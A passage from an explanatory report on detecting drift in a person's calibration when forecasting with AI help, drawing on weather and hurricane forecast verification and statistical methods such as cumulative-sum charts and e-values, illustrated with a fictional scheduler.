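| 70% | 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 57–83% |
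| 80% | 76% | 60 | 44 | 73% | 72–88% |
| 90% | 92% | 100 | 83 | 83% | 85–95% |

The points at 10% and 90% lie outside their bars, on the sides that indicate overly extreme forecasts. No point did in Year 1, but that difference alone doesn't show that she changed, because a person with the same habits in both years could fall just inside a bar one year and just outside it the next. At 90%, the observed frequency fell from 92% to 83%, a drop of only 1.7 times its standard error.

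The fitted lines use all the judgments and allow a direct comparison:

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments at 10% or 90% | 120 | 190 |
| Slope (standard error) | 1.02 (0.10) | 0.69 (0.07) |
| Intercept (standard error) | −0.03 (0.12) | 0.04 (0.12) |
| Calibration error, uncorrected | 0.0022 | 0.0076 |
| Discrimination | 0.092 | 0.067 |

The slope fell by 0.34, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. If her outcomes are independent, chance would produce a change this large less than 1% of the time. She can conclude that she has become over-extreme, but the size of the change is uncertain (95% interval about 0.1 to 0.6). On the fitted line for Year 3, events she puts at 90% happen about 82% of the time. There is no sign of a general bias in either year.

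Guthrie and Franck's method converts the fit into a probability that a forecaster is calibrated. Starting from even odds, it gives 99.7% for Agnes in Year 1 and about 10% in Year 3. These figures depend on the starting odds, which Guthrie and Franck chose only for illustration.

Over-extremity explains only part of her decline. Her Brier score rose by 0.030, and about five sixths of the rise came from lower discrimination. Relabelling her Year 3 judgments would improve her score by 0.008 at most, and probably by about 0.003 once she corrects for chance. On the diagram, her lower discrimination appears as a smaller vertical spread. The observed frequencies of events she put at 10% and events she put at 90% were 85 points apart in Year 1 and 63 points apart in Year 3.

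If linked delays halved the effective number of judgments in both years, the change in slope would be only about twice its standard error, which is borderline. Two yearly diagrams also can't distinguish a gradual drift from a sudden change during Year 2. A test that updates after every outcome is better suited to dating a change. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chart of this kind.

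## What have weather services learned from scoring forecasters beside improving machines?

US weather forecasters and their machine guidance have improved together for about fifty years. The forecasters were usually slightly more accurate than the guidance that the National Weather Service scored them against, but by 2012 they were not clearly better than the best automated rain forecasts. In 2025 an AI model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms better than the National Hurricane Center did at most lead times.

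The weather services also developed careful ways to compare people with machines, which a firm like Agnes's can copy. But they rarely recorded what forecasters thought before reading the guidance, so their archives can't be used to tell whether unaided judgment has changed.

### Forty years of rain and temperature forecasts

The Weather Service, then called the Weather Bureau, began giving the public rain probabilities across the country in 1965. In 1966 it set up a national programme to score its forecasts. According to Dallavalle and Dagostaro's *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*, the programme stored some of each local office's forecasts, those for one or more cities, with the guidance for the same place and period and the weather that followed.

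Every rain forecast gave the probability that at least 0.01 inches would fall at a particular station in a particular 12-hour period. The programme scored two sets of forecasts a day, each covering three periods, which made about 2,190 probabilities a year for each city. Agnes would need more than five years to log as many.

Human forecasters at a national centre wrote the guidance until January 1972, when PEATMOS, the statistical system from the Great Falls and Seattle experiment, replaced their rain probabilities. PEATMOS and its successors applied statistics to a physical model's output.

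Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth, in *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts*, followed 79 stations up to the summer of 2014. In the later years they paired each local forecast with guidance available several hours earlier, so the guidance was never based on newer information than the forecaster had. By the end, local forecasts two days ahead were as good as forecasts one day ahead had been 10 to 20 years before. The guidance had also improved greatly.

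The local forecasters usually beat the machine guidance, but Dallavalle and Dagostaro found that the guidance gave better rain probabilities about two days ahead in three consecutive seasons from autumn 2002. The Weather Service had just changed which guidance it used for the comparison. Until then, the "official" guidance was whatever the collection software picked up, even if a newer or more accurate product existed. From 1993 to 2002 it came from a single model, although forecasters could often read guidance from other models. Some of the forecasters' earlier lead may therefore have been due to comparing them with outdated guidance.

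Guidance can also get worse. In 2010 and 2011 the Weather Service changed the global model behind its statistical guidance. The guidance became less accurate because its equations had been fitted to the old model's typical errors, and the new errors were different. The Weather Service did not refresh the guidance until January 2015. Agnes's firm could make the same mistake if it learned to read its AI's 90% as 80% and kept doing so after the supplier had fixed the overconfidence.

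Even in this careful programme, what was forecast and how it was scored sometimes changed. Forecasters used to predict the lowest temperature of the night, while the guidance predicted the lowest of the calendar day. In the mid-1980s the guidance switched to predicting the night's low, and the programme began estimating night-time temperatures in a new way. The errors of both forecasters and guidance fell, so part of the long improvement in those forecasts came from a closer match between what was predicted and the temperatures used to score it.

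The forty-year series also can't show whether any individual forecaster drifted, because it scores offices and few people work in one office for forty years. Both studies report the rain forecasts' Brier scores without splitting them into calibration error and discrimination, so the probabilities could have grown too extreme even as the scores improved.

### What millions of probabilities reveal about calibration

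Bickel, Floehr and Kim examined calibration directly in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, using 12.8 million rain probabilities collected for 734 US stations between November 2008 and October 2010. About 1.4 million came from the Weather Service and the rest from two companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather.

With so many forecasts, chance has almost no effect on a reliability diagram. If a forecaster says 70% on 10,000 independent occasions, the standard error of the observed frequency is about half a percentage point. For Agnes's 80 judgments at 80%, it was 4.5 points.

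By this standard, most of the Weather Service's probabilities were miscalibrated. In the warm half of the year, its next-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would have been more accurate had it raised them by about five points. The error is statistically clear but matters little, because being five points off adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, and the average score of those next-day forecasts was 0.110. Large samples can reveal errors too small to affect most decisions, so a report on calibration should give an error's size as well as the evidence that it exists.

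The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because one storm can bring rain to hundreds of stations. If the results of any two forecasts for the same day had a correlation of 0.05, 734 stations would count as about 20 independent stations by the formula used earlier for the Nvidia forecasts. Two years of forecasts at one horizon would then count as about 14,000 independent forecasts instead of about half a million. Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges for a calibrated forecaster assume independence and are therefore too narrow.

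Some of the errors came from decisions about what to publish. The Weather Channel avoided saying 50% because it thought viewers would take this to mean it didn't know. When it gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day in the warm season, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when it said 80%. The Weather Service's website usually left out chances below 20%, and the researchers counted the blanks as zero. This probably explains part of the gap three days ahead in the warm season, when the average forecast was 16% but it rained 22% of the time.

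Agnes could create similar errors if she logged the number she tells the site manager. She might believe 60% but tell him 70% to avoid an argument. The log should contain the probability she believes, and a separate field can hold what she told him.

In the large sample, the Weather Service's skill in the cool half of the year fell from 47% one day ahead to 41% two days ahead and 33% three days ahead, measured against always stating the average frequency of rain. Nearly all of this decline came from discrimination, while calibration error hardly changed. Forecasters knew less about later days, but they adjusted their probabilities accordingly. If Agnes starts making her forecasts earlier in each project, her discrimination will probably fall even if her judgment is as good as ever, so she should compare years using forecasts made equally far ahead.

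CustomWeather stated probabilities to the nearest percentage point. For forecasts up to six days ahead, rain was usually slightly more frequent with each one-point increase in the stated probability, so the extra precision was mostly real. Agnes makes 400 judgments a year, too few to check for such small differences in her own log, so steps of ten points are precise enough for her.

### Snellman's warning and the evidence since

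As computer guidance improved, some meteorologists worried about its effect on forecasters. In *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, Stuart, Market and colleagues credit Leonard Snellman with first describing forecasters' growing reliance on computer models, in 1977. Snellman feared that forecasters would stop practising meteorology and simply pass on the computer's output, which he called "meteorological cancer". Lance Bosart later warned that, as automation increased, forecasters might lose the ability to recognise the important occasions when they should depart from the guidance.

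The fullest evidence on what people add to automated forecasts comes from Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. This national centre forecasts where heavy rain will fall. The researchers used the threat score, which is the area where at least an inch of rain in a day was correctly forecast, divided by the total area where that much rain was forecast, fell, or both. Higher scores are better. The table compares the centre's forecasters with four automated products for the first day ahead.

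| Automated forecast | Hours available before the centre's forecast | Forecasters' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| US regional model | 7 | 20–40% |
| US global model | 5 | 20–40% |
| European model | 3 | 5–15% |
| Corrected blend of many models | 1 | None detectable in 2012 |

The 20–40% advantage over the two American models lasted for two decades, but it reflects more than human judgment. The forecasters had several hours of newer observations, and in later years they could also read the European model. Someone who copied the European forecast would have beaten both American models too. The corrected blend is the fairest comparison, because it combined many of the same models, removed some of their known errors and came out only an hour before the forecasters' own predictions. The forecasters did no better than the blend, even on days with three inches of rain, when one might expect experience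 to matter most.

Baars and Mass (2005) had reached a similar conclusion, finding that a simple average of several guidance products was as good as the Weather Service's forecasters or better in most comparisons. *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022) cites their work among the evidence that machines may surpass human skill.

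The temperature forecasts give less reason for Bosart's concern. When the centre's forecasters changed the statistical guidance by a degree or so, they reduced its error by about 5%. When they changed it by 8°F or more, which they rarely did, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. They seem to have recognised many of the cases where the guidance was badly wrong, though again they may have got the idea for these changes from another model. A corrected average of the European centre's forecasts was more accurate than the forecasters' own at five to seven days ahead.

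Novak and colleagues also found that the forecasters' advantage over the European rain forecast nearly doubled in five years, perhaps because they were learning when to depart from it. People who merely passed on computer output would not have achieved this. But all of these results concern aided forecasts, while Snellman's warning also has implications for how well forecasters would do without the machine. In Agnes's invented three-year log, her aided score improved while her unaided judgment got worse. The same could have happened to forecasters without showing up in the weather archives.

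In the 1972–1973 experiment, forecasters recorded a first forecast before seeing the guidance, but the experiment lasted only one winter. So neither Snellman's critics nor his supporters have a long series of unaided forecasts to cite.

One study, by Huntemann and colleagues, hints that forecasters may adopt the errors of their guidance. Its reliability diagrams for September 2012 to September 2014 show that both the official forecasts and the American guidance tended to give probabilities that were too low when rain was likely. Experimental guidance based on the European model, which forecasters did not yet use routinely, was very well calibrated.

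This pattern would appear if forecasters had copied the guidance's caution or if they had been too cautious all along. Bickel and colleagues found official probabilities that were too low several years earlier, which fits the second explanation.

### The first hurricane season with AI

The National Hurricane Center is the best current example of people and AI forecasting side by side. Every six hours, its forecasters predict each storm's position and wind strength at eight horizons from 12 to 120 hours ahead. They first used AI-based models in real-time operations in the 2025 season. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues scored the official forecasts and the models after the season in *Forecast Verification Report* (2026).

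The US National Hurricane Center compares forecasts only on identical cases. A storm position counts only if the official forecast and every model in the table made a prediction for it. The center also uses only guidance that forecasters could have had in time. For example, the official forecast based on noon data goes out at 3 p.m., but the main US model isn't ready until about 4 p.m. The center therefore takes that model's previous run, shifts it to match the storm's current position, and scores the shifted version.

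The 2025 Atlantic results show why forecasters and models should be compared on identical cases. In the 135 cases of the joint comparison, the official forecasts missed the storm's position 48 hours ahead by an average of 49.2 nautical miles, while Google DeepMind's model missed by 41.4, or 16% less. The official average over all 148 cases was 53.4, and using that figure would inflate the model's lead to 22%. The 13 extra cases had an average official error of about 97 nautical miles. DeepMind's model wasn't available for the first two storms of the season, so its average excludes some difficult forecasts.

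On identical cases, the Atlantic errors in nautical miles (1.85 km each) were:

| Hours ahead | Cases | Official forecast | DeepMind | DeepMind's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 193 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 4% |
| 24 | 170 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 15% |
| 48 | 135 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 16% |
| 72 | 103 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 18% |
| 96 | 78 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 2% |
| 120 | 59 | 168.5 | 173.1 | −3% |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind as slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. That fits the 12-hour result, but a 15–18% lead from 24 hours onward seems more than slight. The official forecasts beat every other model at most horizons. For wind strength, DeepMind and the official forecasts were about equal at most horizons in the Atlantic, but the official forecasts were better in the eastern Pacific.

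These results are less certain than the number of cases suggests. The joint Atlantic comparison covers only about eleven named storms, with a new forecast for each every six hours. If a model has the steering winds wrong for one hurricane, the same error may appear in a dozen forecasts. Agnes has the same problem if she updates her forecast for one permit every week and counts each update as a separate judgment.

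### Scoring against a baseline

Some seasons are harder to forecast than others, so the center also calculates skill. Its baseline for a storm's path is a simple statistical model that knows how past storms moved and what this one has been doing, but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. The baseline's average error at 48 hours was 190.6 nautical miles in 2025, so the official skill was:

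(190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6 = 72%

The wind forecasts show why this adjustment is useful. Official skill at 48 hours rose slightly, from 39% to 41%, even though the official error was 13.7 knots, 37% above the previous five-year average of 10.0. The error of the wind baseline rose by 40%, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, partly because rapid strengthening was unusually common. The center missed its government target, which uses the raw error.

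The fixed rule in Agnes's log serves the same purpose as this baseline, which is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Between 1990 and 2009, the baseline's yearly error explained 67% of the variation in the official 24-hour path error, but only 23% at 120 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues consider the baseline suitable for a whole season but less useful for a single storm. Agnes should likewise use her rule to compare years, not to excuse one bad month.

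### Were the storm probabilities calibrated?

The center also states the probability that an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. Forecasters choose these probabilities themselves, in steps of 10%. Unlike forecasts of position and wind speed, the probabilities show how sure the forecasters were.

They made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 and 721 for the eastern Pacific. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated in both regions, although Atlantic storms formed slightly more often than forecast when the stated probability was 70–90%. The seven-day probabilities were too low between 10% and 30% in the Atlantic and over most of the scale in the eastern Pacific.

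Forecasters who follow one disturbance for five days add 20 linked forecasts to the diagram, so one season provides too little data to establish a small error. The low bias at seven days is more convincing because it also appears in both regions when the center pools 2023 to 2025. Two of those seasons came before the AI models, so AI is an unlikely cause. The center published no AI probabilities for the same disturbances, so nobody can compare the forecasters' calibration with the models'.

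### The 2026 season

DeepMind's lead continued in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's errors in predicting storms' paths were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones at five days. The two were about equal on wind strength. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) found DeepMind still ahead on paths in mid-October, again in preliminary figures.

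A change in where storms formed could explain much of DeepMind's apparent improvement, which looks largest at long range. In 2025, DeepMind had no lead at five days in the Atlantic but already led by 22% in the Pacific, and the 2026 figures combine the two. The Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane in 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific.

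The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, attracted a lot of attention. Three days ahead, DeepMind predicted when it would reach the Florida Panhandle to within a few hours. The traditional European and American systems placed the landfall too far west and at least a day too late. DeepMind's forecast was valuable to people in Florida, but one storm adds little to the evidence on average accuracy.

### Official forecasts already contain the AI's advice

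The center's forecasters see DeepMind's output before they issue the official forecast, so these tables compare AI with people who had its help. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the forecasters began incorporating that output in 2025.

Suppose a forecaster working alone would have placed a storm 100 miles too far north. The AI places it 60 miles too far north, and the forecaster moves halfway towards the AI's position, so the official error is 80 miles. The tables would show the official forecast as 20 miles worse than the AI, although the forecaster's unaided forecast would have been 40 miles worse. If the forecaster had copied the AI, the gap would be zero, and the comparison would contain no information about the forecaster's own ability.

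AI may also have improved the official forecasts. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the center's forecasts of storm paths set accuracy records at every horizon from 24 to 120 hours. The storms were somewhat easier to forecast than usual, but skill at 72 hours also rose to 76%, from an average of 69% in the previous five years. DeepMind's model, other guidance and ordinary variation between seasons could all have contributed, and without first forecasts there is no way to tell how much each did.

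In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett encourages people to rely on the official forecast because it is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. The National Hurricane Center's own 2025 tables contradict the claim about skill for storm paths, since DeepMind's model was more accurate than the official forecast in the Atlantic up to 96 hours and in the eastern Pacific from 36 hours onward. His claim about consistency is stronger. Models can shift a storm's predicted path back and forth every few hours, while forecasters change it gradually so that officials can plan evacuations. Local 10 notes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this.

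So a forecaster may privately agree with the AI's new path but publish only part of the change. The official forecast could then be worse than the forecaster's own judgment, which is another reason for Agnes to log what she believes before she decides what to tell others.

### Which practices transfer to other work?

Agnes's log already follows most of the weather services' methods, with fixed questions, saved AI forecasts and a fixed baseline. She can also do as they do and compare herself with the AI only on identical cases. If the AI returns no probability for some jobs, she should leave those jobs out of both scores in that comparison and report how many she left out.

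She can't collect outcomes as quickly as a rain forecaster, who learns the results of several forecasts every day. A permit may take months, and the AI may have changed by the time she has enough outcomes to score.

Meteorologists also agree on how to measure what happened. A rain gauge shows whether it rained. A hurricane's path is harder to establish, because specialists have to reconstruct it afterward and smooth out brief wobbles, but they follow a common procedure. Outside meteorology, some outcomes are as easy to check as rainfall, such as the date on a permit. It is harder to judge whether a supplier was "reliable" or a new hire "worked out", and the person who made the forecast may also be the one judging the outcome.

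The biggest difference between weather forecasters and people who decide with AI help is that weather forecasters can't change the outcome they predict. Suppose Agnes gives each of 100 permits a 40% chance of arriving on time, and 40 of them would do so if left alone. She then telephones the permit office about all of them, and her calls get 30 of the other 60 issued on time. Seventy permits arrive on time, so her forecasts look 30 points too low, even though they were accurate for permits left alone.

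She can reduce this problem by first deciding what she will do, then logging the probability that the permit arrives on time given that action. For these permits she would aim to say 70%. She should also score the cases where she intervened separately from the rest, because a change in how well her phone calls work could otherwise look like a change in her calibration.

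## How many judgments does it take to detect a slow drift?

If events that Agnes puts at 80% start happening 75% of the time, she needs about a year of judgments to detect the change, provided she uses her whole log. A fall to 70% takes about four months to detect. These estimates optimistically assume that she learns every outcome immediately and that the outcomes are independent. If she looks only at the judgments she put at 80%, the fall to 75% takes more than six years to detect.

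### The basic calculation

Suppose Agnes states a probability p and the events really happen with frequency f. An ordinary test needs this many judgments at p to detect the gap:

n = [1.96 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(f(1 − f))]² / (p − f)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it finds a real gap of this size four times in five. For a fall from 80% to 75%:

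n = (1.96 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.433)² / 0.05² ≈ 530

For a fall to 70%, the same calculation gives (1.96 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.458)² / 0.10², or about 140 judgments. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

Agnes made only 80 of her 400 judgments in Year 1 with 80% confidence. At that rate, she would need 6.6 years to collect 530 and 21 months to collect 140. To find out whether her calibration has changed, not just whether she is miscalibrated now, she also has to allow for chance in the earlier period. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% in the share she gets right takes about 1,100 judgments at 80% confidence in each period.

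She can detect drift much sooner by fitting the log-odds line to the whole log. If her probabilities have become too extreme across the scale, a fall from 80% to 75% corresponds to a slope of 0.79, and a fall to 70% to a slope of 0.61. With her Year 1 mix of probabilities, the slope test needs about 550 judgments to detect the smaller fall and 140 to detect the larger one. These totals are close to the earlier ones, but every judgment now counts towards them, so she needs 17 months for the smaller fall and 4 months for the larger. The gain depends on the error having the same form across the scale. If only her 80% judgments went wrong, the other 320 a year would dilute the evidence.

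*A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) reports a simulation of a test that sorts a medical model's predictions into ten risk groups. The test detected a slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients, and Agnes takes five years to make that many judgments.

A loss of discrimination is harder to detect, because Agnes has to look for it in her Brier score, which is noisy. Her unaided score rose from 0.160 in Year 1 to 0.190 in Year 3, but that rise is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. She would need more than 1,000 judgments in each period to detect a rise of that size reliably.

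### Why monthly checks produce false alarms

A 5% test gives a false alarm one time in twenty if Agnes runs it once, on a date she chose in advance. If she runs it every month and acts on the first significant result, each test gives her another chance of a false alarm.

Medical researchers met this problem when they checked clinical trials before the planned end. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers repeat a 5% test on accumulating data. The chance is 14% with five tests, 19% with ten, 25% with twenty and 32% with fifty. Agnes would make 48 monthly checks in four years, so she would have nearly a one in three chance of a false alarm even if her calibration never drifted. If she tested each month's judgments separately instead, the chance would reach 46% in the first year.

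Agnes can control false alarms in two ways. With the cumulative-sum chart, she chooses how often she is willing to have one, such as once in ten years on average. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses this measure, called the average run length. With the e-value, she limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, which often means waiting longer to detect a real change (*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, 2026).

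### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total of evidence for one kind of drift. Factories have used such charts since the 1950s, and Franck and colleagues adapted them to probabilities.

Agnes first chooses the drift she wants to catch. Franck and colleagues describe it with the log-odds line, which can also be written in terms of odds:

true odds = δ × (stated odds)^γ

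Here γ is the line's slope and the logarithm of δ is its intercept. Agnes is worried about over-extremity, so she sets γ to 0.79 and δ to 1. Under this alternative, events she gives an 80% chance happen 75% of the time, and events she gives a 90% chance happen 85% of the time.

Each outcome then changes the total by the natural logarithm of a ratio, the outcome's probability under the alternative divided by its probability if she is calibrated. For an event she put at 80%, the total changes by ln(0.25/0.20) = 0.22 if the event doesn't happen and by ln(0.75/0.80) = −0.06 if it does. The total never goes below zero.

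| She states | Did it happen? | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | +0.22 | 0.22 |
| 80% | Yes | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| 90% | Yes | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| 90% | No | +0.40 | 0.50 |
| 60% | Yes | −0.03 | 0.47 |

The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a control limit. Franck and colleagues recalculate this limit for every new judgment. Their software simulates thousands of outcomes for the judgment as if the stated probability were right, and adds the resulting points to totals from earlier simulations that had not raised an alarm. It then sets the limit so that only a chosen share of the simulated totals exceeds it. If Agnes chooses 1 in 4,000, she will have a false alarm about once in ten years. If the limit were constant, a standard approximation would put it at about 3.3.

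With that limit, a sudden fall from 80% to 75% raises an alarm after about 350 judgments, or 11 months, if the total is at zero when the fall happens. A fall to 70% raises one after about 140 judgments, or four months.

In Franck and colleagues' simulations, the chart needed an average of only 28 judgments to detect a slope of 0.5. But that is a severe drift, in which events forecast at 90% happen 75% of the time. The simulations also allowed a false alarm about every 200 judgments, which would mean two a year for Agnes.

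They also applied the chart to a model that estimates the probability that a picture shows a vehicle rather than an animal. They trained and recalibrated the model without any pictures of birds or planes, then introduced these at the 3,501st picture. The over-extremity chart signaled at the 3,533rd. Charts for excess caution and for probabilities that were too high did not detect the change, so anyone who doesn't know which drift to expect needs several charts. The change was sudden, and half of the later pictures showed birds or planes. A person's habits may change much more slowly.

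### The e-value as a running bet

An e-value measures evidence as winnings from a bet. Suppose a sceptic starts with €1 and bets that Agnes's 80% really means 75%. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) gives the payoff for a yes-no event. If Agnes states a probability of p and the sceptic believes it is q, the sceptic's money is multiplied by q/p when the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) when it doesn't.

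In this case, a hit multiplies the sceptic's money by 0.9375 and a miss by 1.25. If Agnes is calibrated, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1, so the sceptic can't expect to make a profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the money ever reaching €20 is then at most 1 in 20. Agnes can check the bet every day without increasing that chance.

If the events really happen 75% of the time, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of

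0.75 × ln 0.9375 + 0.25 × ln 1.25 = 0.0074

per judgment. Reaching 20 to 1 requires growth of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 400 judgments on average. If the events happen 70% of the time and the sceptic bets on 70%, the average growth is 0.028 and the bet takes roughly 105 judgments.

For the fall to 75%, half of these bets reach 20 to 1 within about 300 judgments, but one in ten takes more than 800. After 530 judgments, about three in four have reached 20 to 1, while the ordinary test detects the fall four times in five. So being free to check at any time reduces the chance of detection only slightly here, although the sceptic has the advantage of betting in only one direction.

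The points on Agnes's chart are the logarithms of these multipliers. The chart differs from the bet mainly in that its total can't fall below zero, whereas the sceptic keeps losing money while Agnes is calibrated. If the sceptic bets on Agnes's whole log and the drift is there from the start, the bet takes about 13 months to reach 20 to 1. If Agnes is calibrated for two years first, the €1 typically shrinks to less than a cent, and the sceptic then needs nearly three years to detect the drift.

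The sceptic can avoid this by dividing the €1 into twenty equal parts and starting a new bet with one of them each quarter. The guarantee still holds for the whole five years. But a single part has to grow 400-fold to reach €20 by itself, which takes a little over two years. The chart is faster because it is designed to allow an occasional false alarm.

In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) spreads the money over every possible starting date and looks for any change in calibration. The method therefore reacts to improvements too, but not to a forecaster who has always been equally overconfident. In simulated data, it took an average of 77 forecasts to detect an abrupt change, 189 to detect a gradual one, and 1,919 to detect one that began in one part of the data and spread in stages. Farran warns that the method is weak after a long stable period, which is when Agnes would most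 need it.

### What the bets have found

In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021), Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel applied e-values to forecasts of temperature, wind and rain at 22 German weather stations. At each step, they used past errors to estimate what kind of miscalibration to bet on.

The wind forecasts for Schwerin show why it helps to follow the bet over time. They were biased in one direction and later in the other, so over the whole period of about five years the errors cancelled out and the forecasts looked calibrated. At the end of 2011, the bet stood at more than 10 million to 1, but the sceptic kept betting on the old error after the bias switched and ended with almost nothing. A falling e-value can therefore mean either that a forecaster has become calibrated or that the error has changed direction.

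Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, found similar episodes in forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Until late 2022, the sceptic made almost no profit by betting against one model's month-ahead forecasts of euro-area inflation. The bet's payoff then rose to about 10 million to 1 because the model had underestimated its uncertainty during the inflation surge. An ordinary test on the whole period did not detect the problem (p = 0.815).

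The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the ordinary test in that comparison, is not a strong benchmark for this kind of error. Arnold and colleagues' simulations had already shown that it is less sensitive than e-values to forecasts with too much or too little uncertainty. The bets also missed some problems. For simple US forecasts that assumed inflation would not change, the ordinary test gave strong evidence of miscalibration at longer horizons, while the evidence from the bets weakened.

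Henzi and colleagues applied their e-value test to a model that predicts credit card defaults in Taiwan. The usual grouped test gave p-values from 0 to 0.91 for the same predictions, depending on how they formed the groups. The e-value test doesn't require that choice, and it gave clear evidence of miscalibration. In their simulations, however, it had less power than the grouped test.

All these applications monitored models. The closest precedent for monitoring people comes from surgery. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend cumulative-sum charts that allow for each patient's risk, because combining results over long periods can delay detecting a problem. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* describes a chart of one surgeon's operating times that gave its first signal at the 52nd operation. Agnes's chart would track how well her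 stated probabilities match events, rather than what happens to patients. The same arithmetic applies, but nobody seems to have shown how such a chart performs on years of one person's judgments.

### Late and linked outcomes

If Agnes learns outcomes an average of two months after her judgments, her alarms come about two months later too. Late outcomes can also bias the chart. Her questions ask whether something will happen by a planned date, so a permit that comes early counts as a success at once, while a late one can't count as a failure until the date passes. If she enters outcomes as they arrive, the recent part of her log will contain too many successes. To avoid this, she should enter every judgment on its planned date.

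Judgments also overlap when she makes new ones before the old ones settle. Suppose that each month an economist forecasts inflation three months ahead. The January, February and March forecasts can all miss because of the same shock in late March, so multiplying their payoffs would count that shock three times. Arnold and colleagues divide such forecasts into three bets and average the results. The first bet covers January, April and July, the second covers February, May and August, and the third covers March, June and September, with each continuing at three-month intervals.

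This slows detection because each bet uses only a third of the forecasts. The economist also needs a stricter threshold to keep the guarantee while watching continuously. The average of the three bets' highest values so far must pass about 60 to 1, instead of 20 to 1. For forecasts twelve months ahead, it must pass about 135 to 1. In Grob and colleagues' euro-area data, twelve bets had at most 175 forecasts between them, which helps explain why the method often lost power at long horizons.

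Outcomes can be correlated even when they don't overlap in this regular way. Suppose Agnes makes ten judgments about each building site, and any two outcomes within a site have a correlation of 0.1. If we apply the formula from the Nvidia example to each site, her 400 judgments are worth about 210 independent ones. Detection takes longer, and false alarms become more common if she ignores the correlation. A chart designed for one false alarm in ten years would give one every two or three years, because a single bad site can add several misses at once. She needs a higher control limit, which she can find by simulating whole sites instead of single judgments.

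With e-values, she could average the payoffs within each month and multiply only the monthly averages. This is safe however closely the outcomes within a month are linked, as long as the months are independent of each other. But with the same bets, the money would grow about fifteen times more slowly.

### When the questions change

Agnes's calibration can appear to drift because her work has changed. Suppose that when she says 80%, the event happens 75% of the time for permits and 85% of the time for deliveries. If she judges equal numbers of each, she looks calibrated at 80%. If three quarters of her questions are later about permits, the events happen 77.5% of the time, although she judges both kinds as before. Separate charts for permits and deliveries would avoid this mistake, but each would have fewer judgments, so a real change would take longer to detect.

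A new mix of easy and hard questions also affects the chart. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* found that patient mix can strongly influence how often surgical charts give false alarms. Franck and colleagues' limits adjust to a new mix because the software recalculates them from the probabilities Agnes states.

### Pooling colleagues

If Agnes's firm had ten schedulers who each logged 400 judgments a year, it would collect 350 in about a month. Pooling their logs would reveal a shared drift, such as one caused by an overconfident AI, much sooner than any individual log could. But the schedulers' aided judgments may share the AI's errors, which would make the effective sample smaller than the total.

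Pooling is a poor way to find one person's drift. If Agnes's figure fell from 80% to 75% and nobody else's changed, the pooled figure would fall by only half a percentage point. The firm would need a hundred times as many judgments to detect a gap that small but would collect them only ten times as fast, so detection would take ten times as long as with her log alone.

The firm can compromise by using e-values. If the schedulers' outcomes are independent, it can multiply their e-values to look for a shared drift. Even if the outcomes are linked, it can average the e-values to look for a drift in any one person. With ten people, Agnes's bet would have to reach about 200 to 1 to bring the average to 20 to 1, which takes 23 months instead of 13. A separate chart for each person would be faster, but if each chart gives a false alarm every ten years, the firm will have about one a year.

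### New versions of the AI

When the supplier replaces the AI, Agnes knows the date when her aided judgments may change. She can start a new bet that day, so she loses nothing on the calibrated years before it. She can also plan one ordinary comparison of the slopes before and after the update. With 400 judgments on each side, this comparison has 80% power to detect a fall in slope of about 0.36. After a fall that size, judgments she makes with 80% confidence would be right about 71% of the time instead of 80%.

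She has to fix the date of the comparison in advance. If she tests four updates a year at the 5% level, she has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, so she should test each at about 1.25% instead. Frequent updates also leave too few judgments between them. With only 100 on each side of an update, she could reliably detect only a fall of about 0.72 or more, which is larger than most updates would plausibly cause. When updates are that frequent, she should treat them as one gradual change and rely on the chart.

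### How long Agnes would wait

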